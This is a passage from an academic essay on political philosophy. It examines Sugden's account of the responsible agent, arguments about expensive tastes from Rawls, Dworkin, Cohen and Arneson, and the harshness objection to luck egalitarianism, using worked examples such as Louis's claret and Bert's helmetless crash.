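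Sugden might reply that he is offering a radically different idea of the continuing person, so saying that his agent is not responsible in the everyday sense proves nothing. Fumagalli answers that this assumes the new idea is a good one, which is what Sugden has to show. Pointing out the faults of multiple-selves models is not enough to show it, because economists have other ways to represent someone whose preferences change.

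The complaint about welfare is a weaker objection to Sugden than the claim about how people behave. He argues that citizens would want to be free to act on their preferences, not that the acting self knows what is best for her. But many citizens may not want this freedom if they regularly try to restrict themselves, so his argument depends heavily on how common self-control problems are.

### The bowl of cashew nuts

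*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) discusses a dinner party from *Nudge*. Thaler put out a bowl of cashew nuts, saw that his guests were spoiling their appetites, and took the bowl to the kitchen. They thanked him at once. Sugden accepts that they wanted the bowl gone, because on the most natural reading they wished they could stop while they were eating. He says much the same of a man on a diet who accepts a dessert while admitting to himself that he shouldn't.

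He contrasts them with a man who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible. An expert may think the man is wrong, but he is not acting against his own judgement. So a nudge towards salad would not make him better off "as judged by himself" the way moving the nuts did for Thaler's guests.

Sugden thinks most people who ignore dietary advice are like this man. He imagines a questionnaire for an overweight cafeteria customer who keeps choosing cake over fruit. One of the eight answers is that she resolves not to have cake every day and then gives in when she sees it. In the other seven she defends her choice, for example by saying that she will eat better when she is older, that her friends eat just as badly, or that her grandparents were fat and lived for ages. A psychologist could find a bias behind almost any of these answers, but she admits to a failure of self-control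 only in the one about giving in. Sugden guesses that few people would choose that answer. Nobody filled in the questionnaire, so he bases his guess on casual observation and general psychology.

Sunstein, in a comment on Sugden's paper, replies that strong majorities in several countries support nudges towards healthy lifestyles. But people can support a nudge because they think it will help their neighbours, and Sunstein acknowledges that general attitudes may not establish what people want for themselves. Lever (2021), in *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control*, cites a more relevant survey by Sunstein, in which 70 per cent of respondents said they had self-control problems. This suggests that such problems are common, though someone who says she has them in general may still stand by her choice to eat cake today.

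Lever also criticises Sugden for judging how common these problems are by how many people pay for ways to constrain themselves. This measure leaves out anyone who relies on willpower and fails. The definition of self-control failure in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* would include them, since it covers anyone who notices a temptation and tries to resist it but gives in.

Lever mainly objects that Sugden's treatment of the dinner guests contradicts his account of the continuing person. The guests had a desire to eat and a desire not to act on it. Frankfurt described this structure, and Sugden elsewhere refuses to rely on it. A responsible agent identifies with all her actions, so Lever concludes that someone with self-control problems cannot be one.

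Sugden's use of the conflict does resemble Frankfurt's, but Lever is wrong to call the guests wantons. A wanton doesn't care which of her desires wins, but the guests did care, and the desire they opposed won. Sugden also uses the conflict for a narrower purpose than Frankfurt does. He treats a person's choices as her own by default, without requiring that she approve of the desires behind them, and makes an exception when she herself says that she is acting against her better judgement. The guests didn't say this about their choice of wine, so he has no reason to look for a higher-order preference there.

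Sugden does not always apply this exception carefully. Lever describes a case from the 2018 book in which a woman resolves at New Year to stop drinking, then has a few glasses of wine at a friend's birthday meal three weeks later. Sugden says she has changed her mind. She may have, but she might equally have spent the evening wishing she could refuse, and the standard in his own 2016 paper would require us to ask her which is true.

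Sugden's account of the guests fits his opportunity criterion only because the nuts were still in the kitchen. Any guest could have gone to get some, so Thaler had removed nothing from their opportunity sets. If Thaler had thrown the nuts away, the guests might have thanked him just as warmly, but under Sugden's criterion it would have been a loss for every one of them. To agree with the guests, Sugden would have to make the amendment that he told Schubert might be necessary.

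## Who should pay for expensive tastes

Thaler's dinner guests didn't have to pay for the nuts, but elsewhere, satisfying one person's wants usually leaves less for other people. A citizen may agree that nobody should interfere with a man's choices and still refuse to help pay for them. She accepts that his choices have authority but holds him liable for their cost.

Philosophers often use expensive tastes to discuss liability. A person with an expensive taste needs more resources than others to be equally satisfied. The taste can be for something as ordinary as warmth, as when someone feels the cold badly and needs thick sweaters and a lot of fuel.

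In "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982), John Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls thought justice should focus on shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need whatever they want from life. Society is responsible for giving citizens fair shares of these goods, and citizens are responsible for adjusting their aims to what they can expect to have. The wine lover's more expensive dinners therefore don't entitle him to a higher income. Rawls argued that citizens help form their preferences, and that excusing the wine lover would mean treating desires as "propensities or cravings which simply happen".

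G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, finds it hard to reconcile making people pay for their expensive tastes with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls would not reward people for trying harder, because how hard they try depends partly on abilities they were lucky to have, and nobody can separate that part from the rest. It seems odd to deny hard workers a reward because they are only partly responsible for their effort, but make wine lovers pay the full price of their wine when they are only partly responsible for their taste.

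Rawls could answer by relying less on control, and Cohen notes that he did so in a later paper. If people know what income to expect, they can plan around it even if they never chose their tastes. Such planning helps someone less if his tastes formed before he found out what they would cost.

### Louis and Ann

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, asks how a rich man should divide his estate among his children. One is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, and one is a poet with humble needs. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he should leave more to the blind child than to the poet, which seems fair, but he should also leave more to the playboy, which most people would resist.

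Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs and then needs extra money to be as satisfied as everyone else. Louis may have good reasons, such as thinking that a connoisseur's life is better. Cohen says that Louis can decide for himself whether to develop the taste, but that other people have no obligation to pay for it.

Suppose Louis and Ann split £200 so that their welfare is equal, and that satisfaction is proportional to money. Before Louis takes up claret, they get £100 each. Afterwards, he needs £140 to be as satisfied as Ann is with £100. If Ann gets £a, Louis gets £(200 − a), and they are equally satisfied when a/100 = (200 − a)/140. This gives Ann £83.33 and Louis £116.67, so Ann pays £16.67 for his taste.

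Louis loses something too, since both of them are now only 83 per cent as satisfied as before. But if they had kept £100 each, he would have fallen to 71 per cent. In a larger group, he would lose almost nothing. If 1,000 people shared £100,000 on the same terms, Louis would get £139.94 and everyone else £99.96, and all of them would be about 0.04 per cent less satisfied than before. If the other 999 then copied him, each person would be back to £100 and only 71 per cent as satisfied as at the start.

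Dworkin would have people share resources equally instead. He imagines an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money and bids until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle. Louis can spend his share on claret, at a price that reflects what other people would have paid for it.

Dworkin also argues that we can't use people's satisfaction with their lives to work out fair shares. Jack and Jill have the same resources and enjoy each day about equally. Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is valuable, while Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, sees little value in hers. Few people would say that Jack therefore owes Jill money. Dworkin concludes that the relevant measure is how much each has reason to regret. People can reasonably regret missing their fair share, but not missing an unfairly large one, so we need to know what a fair share is before we can compare their reasons for regret.

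Cohen replies that this leaves open what the fair share is. It might be an equal share of money, or whatever share gives people equal opportunities for welfare. The reply seems right. The case of Jack and Jill is a reason to reject equal welfare, but not to ignore welfare altogether.

### Whether the taste or its price was bad luck

Cohen agrees that Louis should get nothing extra, but only because Louis chose his taste. In another of Cohen's examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Dworkin would say they have equal shares, since Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

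Pain creates another difficulty for Dworkin. Cohen imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine can prevent. He lacks no physical ability, so the reason for buying him the medicine has to be the pain itself. But welfare can't be all that matters, because a cheerful man who cannot walk still has a claim to a wheelchair. Cohen therefore counts both resources and welfare as advantages, and asks whether people have equal access to them. He admits he has no systematic way to combine the two.

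Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. If a person wishes he didn't have a taste, because it interferes with his plans and causes frustration or pain when he can't satisfy it, Dworkin treats it as a handicap. Otherwise, in Dworkin's view, the taste belongs to the person, and he must bear its cost.

Cohen thinks this exception is too narrow. Someone with a craving may never have asked himself whether he would rather be without it, and it would be unfair to deny him help for being unreflective. Most people with expensive tastes also don't want to lose them. A man who loves hard-to-find music may be glad that he loves it and regret only that it costs so much. Cohen suspects that we sympathise with people who have cravings because they can't help having them. Our sympathy for the music lover might fade if we learned that a wise teacher had warned him not to take up that kind of music.

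Cohen's best point against Dworkin is that people can accept a taste as their own without controlling its price. But if Ann subsidises Paul's camera, she has less to spend on what she enjoys, and she didn't set the price of cameras either. A defender of Dworkin can say that Paul has already had his fair share and that Ann should not have to compensate him because few people share his hobby. Cohen would answer that much of the point of equality is to share the burden of bad luck. The two sides disagree about whether other people's preferences can be bad luck that calls for compensation, or are only part of the background against which everyone gets a fair share.

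Even Cohen would not compensate people for every burden they didn't choose. T. M. Scanlon gave the example of a man whose religion makes him feel guilty. The man may have been brought up in that religion, but he thinks he ought to feel guilty and would not choose to lose the feeling. Cohen accepts that compensating him would be strange, and limits compensation to burdens that people would choose not to bear. The music lover still qualifies for compensation, because high prices are not part of what he values in the music.

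### What opportunities each person had

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, compares the lives that were open to people. He pictures the choices facing Louis and Ann at the start of adulthood as two trees, in which every branch leads to further choices. For their opportunities to be equal, Louis's best path must offer the same expected welfare as Ann's best, his second-best the same as her second-best, and so on. Louis and Ann must also be about equally able to see and follow these paths, unless they are responsible for any difference or better options make up for it.

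If Louis and Ann had equal opportunities when they came of age and Louis then took up claret, he has no claim on Ann. Arneson says the same of someone who gambles and loses, and of someone who gives up part of her own welfare to save whales. This holds even if none of them did anything wrong. But if Louis's parents brought him up to need claret, he started with worse prospects than Ann and may be entitled to more money.

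Louis's claim also depends on whether he could change his tastes. If a £5 course would teach him to enjoy beer just as much, he could hardly insist on £16.67 instead. Cohen likewise thinks someone who could now overcome a disadvantage can ask for help overcoming it, but not for compensation, unless compensation would cost less.

Arneson also denies that people lose their claims by identifying with their tastes. He imagines two poor tribes that both receive a government subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies, and the other uses a cheap drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without being any less committed to its ceremonies.

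Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, shows where Cohen and Arneson disagree. Jude starts with very modest desires, then reads Hemingway and wants to see bullfights. Suppose he used to need £60 to be as satisfied as other people are with £100, and now needs £80. According to Cohen, equal opportunity for welfare would keep Jude at £60, because he chose the new taste. Dworkin would ignore his tastes and give him £100. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him £80, since he would still have less money than anyone else and no more welfare. Giving him £80 seems the most sensible result, but Cohen is uneasy about it because it depends on his loose mixture of resources and welfare.

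### The exchange of 2004

In "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (in *Dworkin and His Critics*, 2004), Cohen clarified that a person's claim to compensation depends on whether he is responsible for the expense of his taste, not for the taste itself. Knight gives an example in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009). Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak, while Harry gets 10 from a £2 hamburger, so Steve can buy 10 units and Harry can buy 50. Steve chose to develop his taste for steak, but steak cost £2 at the time and he couldn't have foreseen the price rise, so Cohen thinks he has a claim to compensation.

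Cohen also changed his mind about some tastes that people choose knowing the cost. He distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes based on a judgement of value. If Louis trained himself to love claret because he judged it a finer drink, Cohen no longer thought Louis should have to pay merely because he had a choice. He thought it unreasonable to expect Louis to turn away from something he cares about deeply just because it is expensive. Cohen came to see the fact that people identify with a taste as a reason to compensate them for it, whereas Dworkin refuses to compensate people for such tastes.

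With the same £200, Louis would receive the following amounts if satisfaction were the only advantage at stake and he could not easily change his taste.

| How Louis came by his taste | Equal resources | Equal opportunity for welfare | Cohen's 2004 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| He trained himself to love claret, knowing the price, because he judged it a finer drink | £100 | £100 | £116.67 |
| He grew up with claret and is glad of it | £100 | £116.67 | £116.67 |
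| He grew up with claret and wishes he didn't want it | More than £100 | £116.67 | £116.67 |

As *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) explains, Dworkin replied that a view like Cohen's amounts to ordinary equality of welfare unless it relies on a doubtful account of luck. Judging by the table, this is because people usually acquire a taste either without choosing it or because they think it worth having, and Cohen would compensate them in both cases.

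Knight reaches a similar conclusion by looking for tastes that Cohen would still refuse to subsidise. Suppose Jerry tries Diet Coke because he has decided to live as a free spirit, and the first sip gives him a taste for it. He made no judgement about the drink, but he could have refused it only by going against his judgement about how to live. Knight argues that if we can't reasonably ask Louis to go against his judgement, we can't ask Jerry to either. Even someone who chooses his drinks by rolling dice has judged that this is a good way to choose.

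Knight suggests that acting against one's own judgement may be so hard that people aren't fully responsible when they follow it. But then careful thought could strengthen Louis's claim on Ann, because the more convinced he became that claret was worth the money, the harder he would find it to give up. It would be hard to explain to Ann why she should pay more for a taste he had considered carefully than for one he had picked up thoughtlessly.

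### If the taste comes and goes

So far, Louis's need for claret has been constant. Suppose instead that in half the weeks he needs £140 to be as satisfied as Ann is with £100, and in the other half he is happy with beer and needs only £100. He learns nothing that would explain the change. He and Ann have £200 to divide every week.

If Louis's mood in a given week decides the division, he gets £116.67 in a claret week and £100 in a beer week. If he and Ann must settle on one weekly sum for the whole year, his mood on the day they decide could change his total for the year by £866.67. They could compromise by giving him £108.33 every week, but he would then be less satisfied than Ann in claret weeks and more satisfied in beer weeks.

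Arneson would use the preferences Louis would have if he thought clearly and calmly with all the relevant information, making allowance for tastes too fixed to change. That would help if Louis wanted claret only because he wrongly believed it was good for his heart. But his taste might keep shifting even after careful thought, just as Sugden's SuperReasoner might still choose a snack by its place on the shelf.

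Bernheim's method would then give a range of £100 to £116.67 for Louis's share. An economist who can't tell whether pasta or chicken is better for Jane can leave the choice to her. But any money Louis doesn't get goes to Ann, so the economist has to decide who gets the £16.67.

Irrelevant influences on people's valuations create a similar problem. In the noise experiment, Betty's higher social security number apparently led her to ask for $2.21 more than Alan. If an airport paid its neighbours whatever they asked to put up with its noise, Betty could get more than Alan without being any more disturbed. A rule based on how people rank the noise against other nuisances might be fairer, because the students' social security numbers had no detectable effect on their rankings.

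In *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, Voorhoeve considers people whose preferences change permanently. He points out that people care which preferences they have, as well as whether they satisfy them. For example, someone may want to have an artist's love of art. If she later loses interest in art, neither her old nor her new preferences give a measure of her welfare that always respects her own view of her good. Using the new ones ignores what she thought it best to want before the change, and using the old ones ignores what she thinks after it.

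Voorhoeve suggests using a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life recognise as valuable. Such a list would probably include warmth, so the person who feels the cold could get help whatever her mood. It would be less likely to include claret, and Paul might not get much help with his photography.

### Identifying with a taste and with a purchase

Dworkin's exception for cravings is hard to apply if Louis's attitude to his taste changes as well. In a claret week he may be proud of his palate, and in a beer week he may wish he could lose the taste permanently. The same taste would then count as part of him in one week and as a handicap in the next. Jane neither identified with her wish for chicken nor wanted to be rid of it. She would still bear its cost, because Dworkin's exception covers only tastes a person would rather not have.

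A changeable taste also weakens the case that Cohen's 2004 essay makes for compensation. It is hard to say that claret matters deeply to Louis if he is just as happy with beer every other week. He might reply, like Jerry, that he values acting on his moods. But then he could ask Ann to pay for any expensive whim, and she would have good reason to refuse.

Sugden's responsible agent identifies with his actions, whether or not he approves of the preferences behind them. Louis can say "I bought that bottle" in any mood, and he can't ask Ann for the money back when he wants beer again. This is simpler than asking whether he identifies with his taste, but it doesn't tell us how much money he should have had when he entered the shop. It also doesn't help with Paul, who complains that he can't buy a camera, because he has made no purchase to identify with.

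Sugden's idea of an opportunity set is more useful here. With £100 each and the same prices, Ann and Louis have the same options, whatever they want that week. Giving Louis £116.67 would add to his options and take some away from Ann. Sugden's criterion doesn't determine how they should divide the money, since each of them would be better off with more. But it lets them compare their shares without deciding which of Louis's moods shows how much he really needs.

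Someone whose taste changes can also cover its cost himself by saving in the cheaper weeks. If Louis gets £100 every week and saves £16.67 in each beer week to spend in a claret week, he has £83.33 for beer and £116.67 for claret, the same division that would have made him and Ann equally satisfied. He is then equally satisfied every week, and Ann pays nothing. He would need some willpower to save, and some initial savings in case a claret week came first. A man who needs claret every week can't do this, because he has no cheaper weeks to save from. If neither man chose his taste, the one who always needs claret has the better claim to Ann's help.

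## Whether it is too harsh to leave people with the results of their choices

If Louis spends too much on claret, he can drink beer until next week's money arrives. But other choices can ruin the person who makes them, and a theory that leaves people with the results of their choices may then seem to imply that everyone else should do nothing to help.

*What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (Albertsen and Nielsen, 2020) quotes in full such a case, described by the economist Marc Fleurbaey in 1995. Bert had a normal upbringing but has become reckless. He loves the feel of the wind in his hair and seldom wears a motorcycle helmet, although he owns one and the law requires it. One morning his mother warns him to put it on, and he tells her he would rather take the risk. He drives carelessly, crashes and injures his head. He has no health insurance and can't afford the operation he needs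 to survive.

In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a similar example. An uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and hits another car. The ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and uninsured, so they leave him to die by the road.

Critics use both examples against luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Cohen and Arneson hold versions of it, and critics usually include Dworkin too. Dworkin distinguished option luck, the outcome of a gamble a person chose to take, from brute luck, which did not result from such a choice. Someone who loses a bet has bad option luck, and someone born blind has bad brute luck.

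1. Justice requires people to make up for one another's bad brute luck, and for nothing else.
2. Bert's injury is bad option luck, because he knew the risk and could have worn his helmet.
3. So, as a matter of justice, nobody owes Bert the operation.
4. But any acceptable theory of justice would give Bert a claim to it.

Some luck egalitarians do say something close to the first step of the objection. According to *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (2008), the moral equality of persons requires each person to bear the burdens of her choices. But a person can think that unchosen inequalities are unjust without thinking that every chosen inequality is just, and several replies to the objection rely on this point.

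Other defenders question the fourth step. Suppose Bert hits a pedestrian and the hospital can save only one of them. Most people would save the pedestrian, so they seem to think that fault matters. But this shows only that fault can determine who gets treated when two people need the same bed. In the original case the bed is free, and turning Bert away would only save money.

### A separate duty to meet basic needs

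In *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010), Shlomi Segall keeps luck egalitarianism as an account of fair shares and adds a separate duty to meet people's basic needs. Under that duty, Bert gets his operation because he will die without it, regardless of how he came to need it.

This reply covers even Bullet Bob, Albertsen and Nielsen's example of a man who plays Russian roulette for a living. His tournaments use very thin bullets, which are more likely to maim a player than to kill him. Bob's eventual injury is about what anyone would expect from his career. He can't complain that it is out of proportion to the risk he took, but he still needs a doctor.

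The reply makes responsibility less important than it first appeared. Luck egalitarians have to say that fairness would allow Bert to die and that some other value overrides it. *Two Demands upon Luck Egalitarians* (2023) objects that anyone who appeals to several values must explain how to weigh them. If the £50,000 for Bert's operation could instead help people who were born with disabilities, Segall's two principles may support different uses of the money, and neither includes a way to weigh one against the other.

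Anderson would also object to the reasoning, because she thinks luck egalitarians fail to treat the victims of bad option luck with equal respect, which is what egalitarians are supposed to care about. Albertsen and Nielsen conclude that this charge of inconsistency is the only version of the harshness objection that causes lasting trouble. A hospital that could easily save Bert but refuses because he chose to ride without a helmet treats his life as less important than other people's. *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism* (2022) replies that a luck egalitarian who starts from a duty to treat people as equals would not support such a policy. That seems right, but then the hospital should save Bert because of that duty, and the distinction between kinds of luck plays no part in the decision.

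Anderson's own ideal, a society in which nobody ranks below anyone else, may also be harsh. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where everyone is equally badly off. A philanthropist offers everyone a vaccine, but a small racial minority refuses it for religious reasons and later suffers stigma and lower status. Anderson's ideal seems to forbid the others to take the vaccine, which would keep the whole population in misery. Albertsen and Nielsen answer that this example doesn't affect the charge of inconsistency, which is about refusing to give help that is easily available.

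### Compulsory insurance

The state could avoid Bert's problem by requiring him to buy insurance. Suppose that each year 1,000 people ride as he does and one of them needs a £50,000 operation. Before the insurer's own costs, each rider would pay £50 a year, and the one who crashed would get his operation without asking anyone for help.

Anderson doubts that luck egalitarians can justify this respectfully. If the reason for the law is that people like Bert can't be trusted to look after themselves, the state is in effect telling them they are too stupid to run their own lives. Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* denies that luck egalitarians have to insult citizens in this way. A legislator worried about hospital bills has a better reason for the law, since she can ask Bert for £50 without judging how sensibly he lives.

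This reason holds only if other people ought to save Bert, or at least will. Insurance can't replace a duty to rescue him if that duty is the reason for requiring the insurance. Compulsory insurance also overrides his choice not to insure, so it protects him from liability by giving his choice less authority. Bert already ignores the helmet law. If he ignores the insurance law too, the surgeon faces the same question as before, unless the state collects the £50 through something Bert can't avoid, such as a tax on fuel.

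Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, gives a reason for sharing such costs that doesn't depend on rescue. Bert decided to go without a helmet for a while, but he didn't decide to have a head injury, and with a little luck he would have avoided one. Fleurbaey argues that people control whether they gamble but not whether they win, and that even those who like gambling rarely like losing. People are therefore not responsible for their luck, whether responsibility is based on control or on preference. Others have concluded that people should bear only the average result of the risks they take. Smokers as a group would have worse lives than non-smokers, but healthy smokers would pay to bring those with smoking-related diseases up to the smokers' average.

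Dworkin objected that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers. In Unhappy Joe's lottery, if 100 people each pay £11 for a ticket and the one winner of £1,000 has to share it, each gets £10 back and loses £1 for certain. Sharing would take away the chance of £1,000, which was all Joe was paying for. Bert, however, wants the wind in his hair rather than the gamble, and he could have it just as well if all such riders shared the cost of their injuries. Fleurbaey accepts that the state may have to allow some risky activities, and he would count the enjoyment of risk as part of a person's well-being. So pooling can protect Bert without abolishing Joe's lottery, if the state can tell risks that people want for their own sake from risks that merely come with something else they want.

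### Fresh starts and old debts

Fleurbaey also proposes to forgive some past choices. Two sisters might each receive £100,000 at 20. One saves it, and the other spends it and at 50 wishes she hadn't. Many people would think it unfair to tax the saver to help her sister. Fleurbaey answers that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom, and that the saver has it too, although she never used it.

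*Fresh starts* separates regret that comes from learning something from regret that reflects a genuine change in preferences. The second kind matters here because the spender may have made no mistake at 20. She wanted different things then, as Jane did at 10:00.

Forgiveness weakens the incentive to save, and people can pretend to regret what they enjoyed. Fleurbaey takes this seriously, and the best policy in his analysis also limits early decisions, for example through compulsory saving. A fresh start also makes a person's claim to help depend on her present attitude. If Bert wakes up in hospital and says the ride was worth it, he has nothing to be forgiven for. Sugden's responsible agent would do worst under such a rule, because he identifies with everything he has done. It would be strange for a surgeon to ask whether Bert was sorry before deciding whether to operate. Regret may therefore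 be a reason to help with the spender's pension, but it can't be the general answer to harshness.

Someone who follows Parfit might instead argue that old debts should be forgiven because a person's connections to her younger self have weakened. In *Distributing freedom over whole lives*, the political philosopher Ian Carter accepts Parfit's reductionism but combines it with an idea he calls opacity respect. Once someone has a minimum ability to reason and choose, other people respect her by not measuring how much more she has. Carter extends this to the connections between the stages of her life. If they reach a minimum, officials should not ask how strong they are.

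*Equal Opportunity, Responsibility, and Personal Identity* (2018) concludes that a person's liability for past choices does not diminish over time, so Mark, who wanted to cash in his pension at 25, could not reduce his later debts by showing that he had become a very different man. But the paper also concludes that the state may limit what people can do to their future selves. In the earlier essay, Carter suggests that people might receive one payment on reaching adulthood and another at retirement. Mark could spend the first on travel and still receive the second at 65.

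This protects the old without requiring anyone to ask how they feel about their youth, and it treats everyone above the minimum alike. But it restricts the young, including those who would have used the whole sum well. It also does little for Bert, who is hurt within hours of making his choice. Carter's first conclusion depends heavily on opacity respect. He says that anyone who rejects opacity respect must find another basis for people's equality, but a judge who spared Parfit's 90-year-old prizewinner would not seem to be denying the old man's equality with others.

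### How large the penalty should be

The replies so far have accepted that if Bert is responsible for his crash, he is also responsible for dying from it. Serena Olsaretti questions this in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009). She argues that any theory of justice needs a principle of stakes, an account of what consequences choices should have. Knowing that Bert chose to ride without a helmet is not enough to determine what he should lose by it.

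Albertsen and Nielsen report Zofia Stemplowska's example of people who arrive late for work. An employer may excuse those who couldn't help it, but she still has to decide what to do about the others. She could dismiss them, dock their pay or make them work twice the minutes they missed. Each rule holds people responsible for being late, and nothing about lateness determines which rule she should choose.

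A crash can cause a head injury without anyone's decision, but whether Bert dies from a treatable injury depends on what the hospital does. The hospital could refuse him, treat him and bill him for £50,000, treat him and fine him £200, or recover the cost from all helmetless riders at £50 each. Bert bears some consequence of his choice under each of these rules.

Olsaretti's argument seems to be the best of these replies, because it identifies the mistake in the objection's first step. But it also weakens the responsibility view considerably, since the fact that someone made a choice only partly settles who should bear the consequences. Luck egalitarians have to get their principle of stakes from somewhere other than responsibility, and if they choose it because it spares Bert, a critic can say that they have assumed what they needed to show.

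*Risk, Responsibility, and Choice* (Hyams 2019) describes Stemplowska's view that people have a claim to be covered against a risk if their interest in being covered outweighs other people's interest in not covering them. Bert's interest in staying alive easily outweighs anyone's interest in keeping £50. A gambler who lost £500 at a casino has a much weaker case, since covering his losses would cost others money and leave no real game to play. The view gives plausible results in both cases, but it does so by comparing burdens, and a person's choice matters only as one factor in the comparison.

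### A good enough chance to choose

T. M. Scanlon reached a similar view of choice in *What We Owe to Each Other*. In his main example, a city has to move hazardous waste away from a residential area, which will release some dangerous chemicals into the air. Officials fence off the site, take precautions with the waste and warn people to keep away. One man goes to look anyway, out of curiosity, and damages his lungs. Another person is exposed because the warning never reached her, although the officials did all they reasonably could to spread it.

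For Scanlon, the curious man can't complain if the officials gave people a good enough chance to avoid the danger, given how important the work was and how burdensome further protection would have been. In that case, their policy is also justified to the woman who never heard the warning, though she chose nothing. Scanlon rejects the explanation that the man forfeited his complaint by going despite knowing the danger. If the officials had put up only one small sign, the man could complain that they should have done more, even if he had read it.

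Scanlon thinks a chance to choose is valuable partly because people's choices tend to get them what they want, though how well they do so varies. A diner who knows the cuisine will usually do better by ordering for herself, but in an unfamiliar restaurant she might prefer to let a friend order. If people's preferences are so unstable that a form's layout determines which pension most of them pick, the chance to pick is worth less to them as a way of getting what they want, and it does less to justify leaving them with the result. An official could accept this without knowing which pension anyone really prefers. Scanlon also thinks people can value choosing for other reasons, such as wanting their lives to reflect their own tastes, so the chance would still have some value.

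Bert had a good chance to avoid his injury, since he had a helmet, the law required him to wear it and his mother reminded him to. That may be enough to show that the state need not have done more to keep him from riding without a helmet, but it doesn't show that a hospital may refuse to treat him afterwards. Treatment is a further protection, and Bert can ask whether its cost is too high for others to bear, just as the people near the waste could ask for a higher fence. Similarly, the officials who justified moving the waste would still have to explain why they left the curious man to choke.

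### When the alternatives are poor

Many choices give people much less of a chance than Bert had. Hyams collects three examples from other philosophers. A woman stays in a county with rare earthquakes because moving to a slightly safer one would be expensive. Some people face an illness that could leave them blind or insane, and the only insurance is unreasonably expensive or covers only part of the loss. A man keeps walking through a lightning storm when he could have lain down on the ground. All of them could have reduced their risk, but it seems wrong to tell them they must bear the loss because they chose it.

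A duty to meet basic needs doesn't fully explain these judgements. If the earthquake cost the woman only part of her savings, she would not be destitute, but she could still say that moving was too much to expect of her. Many luck egalitarians therefore hold people liable for a risky choice only if they had a reasonable alternative. Hyams agrees that this condition fits the examples, but asks for a principle behind it. Otherwise luck egalitarians are just redrawing the line between choice and luck whenever it gives an awkward result. He considers three possible principles.

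One view is that when people have no reasonable alternative, what happens is not really their doing. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example counts against this. A man makes a choice for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to make it if he had been about to choose differently. He had no alternative, yet many philosophers think the choice was fully his.

Olsaretti offers a second candidate, that such choices are not voluntary. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. But the woman in the earthquake zone may stay because she likes her home very much. Her choice would then be voluntary and she would have to bear the loss, which the condition was meant to prevent.

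The third is that other people owed her a reasonable option and failed to provide it. Hyams replies with an example from Arneson, who imagines being determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic. If rain spoils the picnic, the lack of an available umbrella gives him no extra claim to compensation, because he would have left it at home. A defender of this view could limit it to people who would have taken the reasonable option. Hyams answers that whether someone would have taken it depends on which reasonable option we imagine, since a person might have accepted some and refused others.

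Hyams concludes that luck egalitarians must find a better justification, accept liability in cases like the earthquake, or give up the idea that risky choices reduce people's claims. Unstable preferences make his last argument harder to avoid. If the picnicker takes an umbrella in one mood and refuses it in another, there may be no fact about what he would have done, even when we know exactly which umbrella he would have been offered.

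On Scanlon's approach, the question is which arrangement people could reasonably accept before the earthquake. This avoids some of the difficulty of assuming that a choice cancels a claim and then looking for conditions that restore it. A relief fund that paid everyone who stayed might be justified even if a few of them would have stayed whatever their alternatives were, since officials can't find out who they are.

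### Whom people hold responsible

In experiments, people seem to hold others responsible for their choices even when those others had no reasonable alternative. In *Choice and Personal Responsibility* (2022), Alexander Cappelen, Sebastian Fest, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden asked participants to act as impartial spectators and decide whether to redistribute money between two people after one had done better by luck. In some cases the two had no choice about the risk. In others they made a nominal choice between equally good lotteries, or a forced choice between a lottery and a very unattractive alternative. Spectators accepted more inequality after a nominal or forced choice than after no choice at all.

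The nominal choice is the more surprising case. Suppose two people each pick a red or a blue envelope, and both colours give the same even chance of £10 or nothing. The one who gets nothing could not have improved her chances by thinking harder, so her choice had no value to her as a way of avoiding the loss. Spectators were still more willing to leave her with it because she had chosen.

Peter Andre's *Shallow Meritocracy* concerns circumstances that influence people's choices. American participants judged how much money workers deserved for their effort. Through bad luck, some workers had faced conditions that discouraged them from working hard. Suppose one worker is offered 50p a task and does 20 tasks, while another is offered 10p and does 5. The second might also have done 20 at the higher rate. Participants rewarded effort in the same way regardless of such circumstances. Some thought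 this was fair in principle. Others understood that circumstances had affected the workers' choices but didn't adjust for this because they couldn't know what the disadvantaged workers would have done under equal conditions.

These results describe what people believe, but they don't show that picking the blue envelope is a reason for anyone to go without £5 she would otherwise have received. If anything, they give philosophers a reason to be wary of testing theories of responsibility against their own reactions to examples. If the mere presence of a choice makes people harsher, that may partly explain the sense that Bert brought it on himself. The uncertainty of Andre's participants is more defensible, since it resembles Hyams's problem with the umbrella. But not knowing how hard someone would have worked is a poor reason to assume she would have worked no harder.

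### Whether Sugden has to be harsh

Beliefs about responsibility matter to Sugden in a different way, because he looks for terms that actual citizens could accept. But his responsible agent never complains, so Sugden sounds willing to leave Bert by the road.

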